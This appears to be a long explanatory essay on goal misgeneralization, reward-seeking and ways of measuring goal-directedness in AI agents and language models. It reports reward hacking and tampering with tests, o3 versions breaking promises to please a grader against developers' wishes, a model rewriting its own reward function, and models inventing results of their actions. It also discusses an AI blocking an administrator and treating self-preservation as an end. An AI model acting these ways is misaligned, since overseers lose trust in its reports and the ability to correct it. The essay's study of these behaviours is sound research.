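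His example is an agent that learns to escape mazes in which every exit is a red door. The engineers then freeze its parameters and put it in mazes with blue exits and red objects. It might go to the blue doors, wander aimlessly, or go competently to the red objects. Any of these agents could have earned full reward in training, so the reward can't explain why one looks for doors and another for red things, and the difference must be in what each has learned.

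Mikulik, Evan Hubinger and their colleagues introduced terms for the objectives involved.

| Term | What it refers to | In the maze example |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | What the training process scores | Reaching the exit |
| Behavioural objective | What the system's behaviour appears to serve | Reaching exits or reaching red things, since both fit the training mazes |
| Mesa-objective | What the system itself represents and pursues, if anything | Possibly red things, possibly doors, possibly nothing |

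A mesa-objective is an internal goal that training has produced, whereas a behavioural objective is only an observer's summary of the system's behaviour. Mikulik later said that "learned goal-directedness" would have been a better name for the subject, because the worry doesn't depend on the system maximising anything and would still apply to an agent that wrongly pursued red things but did so clumsily.

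Mikulik also argued that the reward function can't be the trained agent's objective, because the agent has no direct access to it when choosing an action. This goes too far. A woman can save money for great-grandchildren she will never meet, because all she needs is an idea of them. A trained system could likewise pursue reward without receiving any, if it had some representation of reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

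In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment much like Mikulik's maze. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agents still moved skilfully to the right.

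Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization. By their definition, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used in training. An agent that simply falls into a pit does not count, because it is not acting capably.

The CoinRun experiment shows that "go right" describes the agent's behaviour better than "get the coin", but it doesn't show that anything inside the agent specifies the right-hand end as a place to reach. A set of reflexes for running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same result, just as a rule for firing at blue made Scott Alexander's robot look as if its goal were to eliminate blue objects. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, but much weaker evidence about internal goals.

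Two related experiments had similar results. In one, agents needed keys to open chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected every key, although half the keys opened nothing. In the other, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following a red expert. It learned to follow anything red. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a red agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the first agent still followed, even though it received a signal that its reward was negative. At least in that setting, it behaved as though following red things mattered more than reward.

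*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how a wrong goal can survive training. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a coin, which is at the right-hand end in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always goes right misses the coin in the remaining level and averages 0.999, while one that looks for the coin averages 1. Training that only gets within 1 per cent of the best possible average may produce either agent. Minimax regret training instead tries to minimise an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. That shortfall is 1 for the agent that always goes right and 0 for the one that looks for the coin. The paper proves that training avoids the problem if it comes close enough to minimising this shortfall. However, the method can be applied only if training can reach the level where the coin is elsewhere.

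Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. They trained twelve agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross or a black ring, using a different object for each agent. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each copy on a different second object, which made 96 more agents. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

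Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually go to the object with the higher score. The predictions were right about 90 per cent of the time for pairs they had not used to work out the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Features of the first object continued to attract agents after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them, and reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's preferences significantly. Someone who knew only the latest reward would therefore have missed part of what the agent pursued. The scores summarise behaviour but don't establish that the agent contains anything like a list of them.

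Nate Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" covers two importantly different cases. An AI that seemed to make people happy in training might have one goal, based on a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but also counts people confined in cells and drugged with opiates as happy. Or it might have several unrelated goals that happened to produce helpful behaviour together until circumstances changed. The first AI needs a better concept of happiness, but a better understanding of the word would not make the second AI care about happiness. Agents that retain some attraction to an earlier object are closer to the second case.

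### Whether a learner comes to want reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questioned the common expectation that very capable learners will pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A person who was a reward optimiser would prefer the brain's reward signal for eating pizza to the pizza itself.

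Turner's argument starts from the premise that reward in policy-gradient training makes some actions more likely in some situations. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the processing that leads to reward, which is about rubbish and bins. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could seize it. But pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that cared about rubbish would foresee that less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

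Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, training also selects for getting rubbish into the bin. If the bin is the only red object around, training selects for approaching red objects too. The scores don't favour any of these motives over the others.

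This is a good reply as long as the motives lead to the same actions. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in response that a system that understands the world well can do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and he expects training to favour such a system over time. Another reader noted that much depends on how often the most rewarded action differs from the one that best completes the task. If they differ only when an AI takes over the whole scoring process, and this never happens in training, no training update favours pursuing reward over the task. But if human raters give an accurate report 8 and a slightly flattering one 9, a system that works out what raters like gains a point on every report.

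Steven Byrnes added that the order of learning matters. An agent that learns to care about the task early, and understands its own training, might avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward. It can do this only if it controls what it explores, which a developer can prevent by choosing its training tasks.

Turner restricted his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly. A program that plans by predicting reward is different because its designers gave it a representation of reward to plan with. AlphaZero, for example, searches possible moves using its own estimates of who will win. Whether a system aims at reward therefore depends partly on how engineers built it.

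A contributor to an online AI safety forum describes the disagreement differently, by distinguishing target states from success metrics. Target states are the situations an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is the quantity that determines how valuable a state is, such as the biological reward signal that follows eating the ice cream. On this view, Turner is right that reward usually isn't a target state, but reward does more than shape behaviour. An animal that keeps learning needs a common measure to compare a food it knows with one that might be better.

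That account is reasonable for an animal that carries estimates of value in its head, but it doesn't follow that every trained system has its own success metric. Once developers stop training a language model, the metric may exist only in their records, while the tendencies it produced remain in the model.

### Language models that consider the grader

The robot in Turner's example learns about rubbish long before it learns about reward. Language models, however, read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before anyone trains them with rewards, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner accepts this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, and he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022.

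Turner still denies that the cheating seen in language models shows that they want reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass a test, which is different from trying to change the reward signal. He reports that when an Anthropic experiment gradually led a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One of his readers proposed an intermediate view, that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", where solving it includes tampering with the tests but probably not with the machinery that records the reward.

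In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study of intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

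| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this extra training, the later version already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore had little effect, while learning that it rewards honesty had a large one. The documents may have made promises more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke fewer of them than before, but that can't explain why the gap between the copies was so much wider later in training.

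The documents set the grader's preferences against those of the company's leaders, so a model that followed the grader's preferences was acting against what it had learned about the leaders. If the documents had described only the grader, a model with the goal of pleasing its developers might have inferred that the developers shared the grader's preferences.

These results go beyond CoinRun by meeting one of the conditions for an internal goal, since the model's behaviour varied while the result it favoured, the grader's approval, stayed the same. The experiment doesn't test whether changing the goal would redirect behaviour, because Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about how to win approval, not how much approval mattered to it. They do cite a relevant finding by Anthropic that suppressing an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour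 and reduced the reward it earned in training.

None of this fully answers Turner. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their models also broke promises to complete a task. Turner has said he would change his mind if ordinary training produced a system that chose a higher reward signal over completing tasks more than 70 per cent of the time and tried to influence the signal itself. The o3 experiment didn't test for this, but it undermines the more comfortable conclusion that trained models will care only about their tasks. A model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes can cause much the same trouble whether or not it would tamper with the reward.

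Training a model to cheat on tests makes the tendency stronger. The researchers applied the same measurement to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and found an average shift of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferences. In a copy trained this way, the shift was 86 points.

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of material, such as harmful advice, can also make it behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links this effect, called emergent misalignment, to goal misgeneralization in game-playing agents. The comparison is a useful warning about generalisation, but broadly bad behaviour isn't by itself evidence of a single new goal, and it may be no more unified than the mixture of goals Soares describes.

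### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

In most of the cases so far, the reward was right but the learning went wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the opposite case, in which a learner does exactly what its reward favours and the result is terrible. A delivery robot can illustrate the three states in their decision problem.

The robot waits at a depot an average of 98 minutes for an order. It then spends a minute loading, for a reward of -1, and a minute delivering, for a reward of 200, before it returns to the depot. It can also stay in the loading bay indefinitely. The designer wants deliveries, and because loading leads to deliveries, she adds a reward of 10 for each minute of loading.

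| State | Average minutes per round | True reward per minute | Designer's reward per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Loading | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| Delivering | 1 | 200 | 200 |

A robot that makes deliveries earns a true average of (200 − 1)/100 = 1.99 a minute, and an average of (200 + 10)/100 = 2.10 by the designer's reward. A robot that enters the loading bay and never leaves earns 10 a minute by the designer's reward, so her reward favours staying there. That robot's true average is −1, the lowest of any policy.

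The designer's mistake is to mix up reward and value. The value of a state includes the rewards that a well-run robot can expect later. In this example, compared with waiting, loading has a value of about 195 and delivering about 198, even though loading itself costs 1. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture:

designer's reward = (1 − *β*) × true reward + *β* × value

If *β* is 0, the designer has rewarded only what she wants for its own sake. With these numbers, the robot stays in the loading bay if *β* is above about 1.5 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome when the final reward is large enough and opportunities to earn it are rare enough.

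A designer can make this mistake without writing the reward herself. In a common method, she watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair, and a program infers the reward from her choices. She prefers a clip of the robot starting to load over one of it still waiting, because she knows what loading leads to. The program treats her choices as judgments of only the rewards within each clip, so it infers that loading is good in itself. With unlimited comparisons of single steps, it recovers each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. Under that inferred reward, staying in the bay scores about 195 a minute and making deliveries scores about 4.

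Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned from an inferred reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In an older experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, and it rode in circles around the destination. Designers don't have to avoid rewarding progress altogether, because it can speed up learning and some ways of doing it leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

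Marklund and colleagues also suggest that this confusion could make an AI treat self-preservation as an end in itself. If its designer wanted it to shut down and rewarded steps towards shutting down, it might stay on to repeat those steps. But such a system would be treating survival as a means of collecting more reward.

In the delivery example, the designer confuses means and ends by building a reward that ignores the difference between loading and delivering, even though she knows it. An observer who misreads a system's goals makes a different mistake. A neighbour who sees the robot in the loading bay all day might say that it loves loading, when it only has a rule to stay put once it gets there. The agents that collected useless keys are a third case, because their designers had rewarded only opening chests, not collecting keys. Correcting the delivery robot's reward would get it to make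 deliveries, but someone would still have to examine the retrained robot to find out whether delivery was one of its goals.

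## Testing for goals, and what tests of language models show

An engineer who wants to know whether a retrained robot has deliveries as a goal can test it in three ways. In a behavioural test, she watches the robot and checks how well that goal predicts its movements. In a causal test, she changes what its actions do, for example by swapping its left and right controls, and checks whether it adjusts. In a mechanistic test, she looks for a state inside the robot that specifies deliveries, alters that state and observes what the robot does. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on toy problems and more recently on language models.

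### How well a goal predicts actions

On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule linking each input directly to an action, or as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. They then use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities from evidence, to calculate from the system's movements how likely each description is.

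Their system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It can be described as a device that responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, or as an agent that heads for one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. Each description is scored as −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability of the triangle's actual moves under that description. A lower score means a better prediction.

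| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
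| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

If the two descriptions start out equally likely, the odds in favour of the better one are *e* raised to the difference between their scores. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, *e*^(18.16 − 11.31) gives odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent.

The triangle that changes balloons got its agent score of 30.30 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed its goal to change. When they assumed a single goal throughout, the score rose to 92.14, and the triangle looked like a device. Assuming a single goal can therefore make a system with several goals look as if it has none.

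MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced this choice between two descriptions with a matter of degree. They ask how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, their measure is

goal-directedness = the largest value, over all *β*, of the average of ln *π*ᵦ(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)

The average is over the actions *a* that the system really takes. *π*ᵦ(*a*) is the probability that an imperfect maximiser would take that action:

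*π*ᵦ(*a*) = exp(*β*·*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β*·*u*(*b*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. When *β* is 0, the imperfect maximiser acts at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The maximiser that best predicts the mouse also goes the right way 80 per cent of the time, which requires *β* = ln 2. The average of ln *π*ᵦ is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69,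 because the same utility function predicts its moves perfectly when *β* is negative.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, for the same reason that a rock maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only the effects of actions. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative.

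The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later result only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result. For example, if a robot can influence whether a parcel arrives only by putting it on the right van, it will score at least as high for loading the van as for getting the parcel delivered, even if it loads the van purely for the sake of the delivery. This makes goals easier to detect, because researchers can find evidence of a goal for next week without waiting until then. But a high score for a goal doesn't show that it is the system's ultimate goal.

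### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. It points out that a method which considers only what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock doesn't meet the definition, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

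In the example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It goes the way it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, choosing right gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese should then start choosing left, once it has had enough attempts to learn about the ice, while a mouse that turns right out of habit will keep choosing right.

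Both mice behave identically on the original ice, so the experimenter can't tell them apart by watching them there. The experimenter has to change the ice and let the mouse find out about the change, because a mouse that wants cheese may slip on its first attempt only because it is wrong about the new ice.

By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained system usually can't adapt to new effects of its actions once its parameters are fixed, but training with those effects would have produced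 a different system.

This is stricter than the four conditions for an internal goal, which the thermostat meets even though it can't discover a new way to reach its set temperature. A language model is an intermediate case. Its parameters are also fixed after training, but it can choose another command after reading that "delete" now only archives files. Experimenters can therefore run a causal test within a single conversation, without retraining the model.

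### Looking inside and changing what is there

A mechanistic test of a neural network usually begins with a probe, a small program trained to read some fact, such as an object's position, from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes on a language model navigating a grid. They recovered from its activations a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and its target square, as well as plans of several moves. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations held less about the layout and later moves and more about the next move.

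A probe can find information that the network never uses, much as a taxi driver may know where the cathedral is while driving to the station. Arghal and colleagues reduce this worry by comparing the model's moves with the decoded maps, which they find broadly consistent. Altering the map would provide stronger evidence. If an experimenter changed the part that records the target's position, and the model moved to the false position while still going around the walls, that part would be functioning as a goal in this task.

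Anthropic, for example, made a change of this sort when it suppressed a model's representation of its grader. Arghal and colleagues also cite earlier research on a network that was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. But that representation is a belief-like state, and altering it would not show what the network was trying to achieve.

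### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Buying a lottery ticket every week cannot establish that a man wants to be richer and overestimates his chances, though most people would explain it that way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split any explanation of his behaviour into a reward function *R*, which is what he wants, and a planner *p*, which turns his wants into actions, mistakes included. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) is the behaviour observed, and many pairs of *p* and *R* fit equally well.

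| What he wants | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| More money | He overestimates his chance of winning |
| Less money | He makes the same overestimate, and always does what would suit someone with the opposite wish |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | He is perfectly rational |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule |

The proof is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the man would do in every situation, including what he would do if the price of a ticket doubled, and all four explanations still fit.

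Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation on which he wants less money is the sensible one with two minus signs added, one to the reward function and one to the planner, so it is hardly any longer. The fixed rule can generate his behaviour with the whole calculation from the sensible explanation, without calling any part of it a want, so it doesn't need an enormous list of situations and actions. The sensible explanation also has to divide the behaviour correctly into wants and mistakes, which takes extra information.

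This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, and their argument assumes that such languages are unreasonable. Their main conclusion still holds, which is that an observer has to add assumptions about how the man's wants lead to his actions. People make these assumptions all the time and often agree about when someone is being irrational, which is why the second explanation sounds absurd.

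Arghal and colleagues note that an experimenter can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the agent is a perfect maximiser and she can observe everything and place it in environments of her own design. This is difficult to apply to people and language models, because they are not perfect maximisers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns evidence from behaviour, and an engineer who can inspect a machine's internals has more evidence than that. If she finds a stored reward function, changes it and sees the behaviour change to match, she can reject the explanation that the machine has no goal and follows a fixed rule. This method alone doesn't let her reject the explanation with two minus signs, in which the machine works against its own reward. For example, a machine that picks the action with the lowest number could be minimising a penalty or working against a reward.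 Hardly anyone would choose the second description, but they would be relying on the assumption that a system's machinery serves its goals, not on anything she found inside.

### The case against objective measurement

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The argument rests on several separate problems, some much more serious than others.

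Rajcic and Søgaard start with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse searching for it from one wandering about. The same problem arises with a stone that can't move, and with a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But zero is a sensible result if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, because the mouse's path through a grid without cheese can't show whether it is seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that such problems could easily be addressed.

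The point about granularity is better. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. One can add a condition to any description of a goal and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. The difference can matter a great deal with AI systems. If a model blocks an administrator from accessing it, people will want to know whether it was protecting itself or only preventing an interruption to its task.

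An experimenter can test between any two of these descriptions by finding a case where they predict different actions, such as offering the mouse bread. She can't test every possible description, and for some there may be no fact to discover, because the mouse has no settled disposition towards, say, mozzarella. Goals can be vague in such cases without being a matter of opinion, just as a mountain has a measurable height even though it has no sharp boundary.

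Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If both are after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods for solving such games become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This limits current measures and is a reason to distrust results from a single agent when many agents will work together. But the limit comes from the amount of computation needed, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. An experimenter can also make the problem easier by replacing one mouse with a mechanical one that follows a known script.

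They argue against mechanistic tests on the grounds that different systems, and different parts of one system, can have the same goal in very different forms. A probe trained on one network may therefore be useless on another. This is correct, and it rules out a universal goal detector, but each system can still be tested separately. One thermostat may use a bent metal strip and another a digital chip, but an engineer can find the setting in either by changing it and watching the temperature.

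Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used classifiers to identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment is weak evidence for this. The networks sorted points into two classes and did not pursue anything. The classifiers also read weights, whereas probes like those of Arghal and colleagues read activations. And a network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks sorted any points differently, the weights contained the information and the classifiers failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the result may reflect the limits of their classifiers, but discount this because both a linear and a non-linear classifier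 failed.

They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without knowing that it is after cheese. But this example supports the distinction between internal goals and attributed outcomes. If an experimenter puts down a yellow plastic block and the mouse runs to it, "something yellow" was the internal goal, and cheese was the usual result. Their other example is an astronaut who thinks she is on her way to the Evening Star, which is in fact Venus. To know where she is going, someone has to look at the sky as well as at her brain. But a fact can depend on something outside the system without being subjective, just as whether a key fits depends on the lock.

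Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study in which cells in the brains of mice tracked how far the animal had got through a task, whatever the goal was. They infer that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This is a good reason for researchers not to look only for a stored representation of the end result. But a record of progress that steers behaviour is still an internal state, and an experimenter could alter it and see whether the mouse stopped too early.

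Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows how well a system fits a particular model of agents, and nothing about the system by itself. The triangle that changed balloons, for example, was an agent under one model and a device under another. But once the model is stated, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, just as anyone can measure speed once a frame of reference is chosen. Their work shows that a claim that a system is "goal-directed" is incomplete without a list of the goals considered, the alternatives they were compared with and the range of situations tested.

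They propose instead to watch agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have intentions. That would be useful, although someone would still have to decide what an agent was persisting in. They are also willing to keep existing measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions.

### Whether language models use what they can do

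Several groups have applied tests like these to language models. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that larger models chose more consistently and fitted a utility function more closely. A single ranking requires consistent choices, but the format of the questions can produce some of that consistency. A model that has to pick one of two options can't reply that it has no preference, as Ana and Ben would about flats A and B. Models may also favour whichever option comes first. If a model picks the first option 90 per cent of the time, whatever it is, and researchers average its answers over both orders, each outcome will score 50 per cent. The model will look indifferent between the outcomes when it is really choosing by position. A model's answers to a questionnaire also don't show what it will do when carrying out a task.

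Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested models on jobs. They wanted to separate lack of effort from lack of ability, so they compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its own skills:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's own skills − random result)

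In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with an error of about 10 per cent each time. The researchers separately tested how well it could measure by asking it for the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the main task. Suppose random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.4 cm and the model's actual towers 16.8 cm. The model's score would be (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

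Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

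The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about a model. But it measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop taking measurements because it is working hard towards that goal instead. The models tested are also old now, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they often invented the results of their own actions.

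Arghal and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had given GPT-OSS-20B, another of OpenAI's downloadable models. They asked it to reach a target square on a grid. Before adding a key to the grid, they checked that the model was responding to the task and not to the grid's appearance. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the target, did not significantly change its performance, although larger grids and more walls made it worse.

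| Grid | Is the key useful? | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No door | No | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with the key on one | No | 67.3% | 71.4%, against 75.5% with no key |

In the grid with no door, three quarters of the model's wrong moves were towards the useless key. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that collected keys they had no chests for, but the effect was small here. The model chose correctly about 97 per cent of the time, so only about 2 per cent of all its moves were wrong moves towards the key. The instructions also explained what keys and doors were, and the model may have taken this as a hint that the key mattered. The result is evidence that the key distracted the model, but not that the model had a second goal.

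### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

When a model fails, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

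| Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues used related formulas for multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the pattern was not due only to harder questions needing more reasoning.

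Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. The group also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were better at it, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

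Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments partly support this, with good evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically make a system's mistakes consistent. This is a reason not to assume that every capable model maximises a single goal.

But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 60 to 2 and variance falls from 40 to 8, error-incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, even though variance is a fifth of what it was. The measure also depends on the target the researchers chose. A model that always tried to please its grader might pass different software tests on different attempts, and its errors would look random to someone who counted only the tests passed.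 In the o3 experiment, a model's promise-breaking closely followed its beliefs about the grader. Researchers found this because they were testing for a particular goal and varied those beliefs. Hägele and colleagues also say they don't think the training objectives were seriously wrong for their tasks. Where an objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

### Which entity has the goal

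A result about "the model" may apply to the trained network, the character it presents in a conversation, the network together with its tools, or a group of agents. These can have different goals, so a result for one may be wrong for another.

A network can play many characters. If its instructions say it is a ruthless chess player, it may try hard to win, and if they say it is a patient teacher, it may let a pupil take back a move. Winning is a goal of the chess player character. To find out whether the network has goals of its own, researchers would have to change the character repeatedly and see what stays the same. This is necessary because, as Everitt and colleagues found, a sentence of encouragement or discouragement in the instructions changed how well a model used its abilities.

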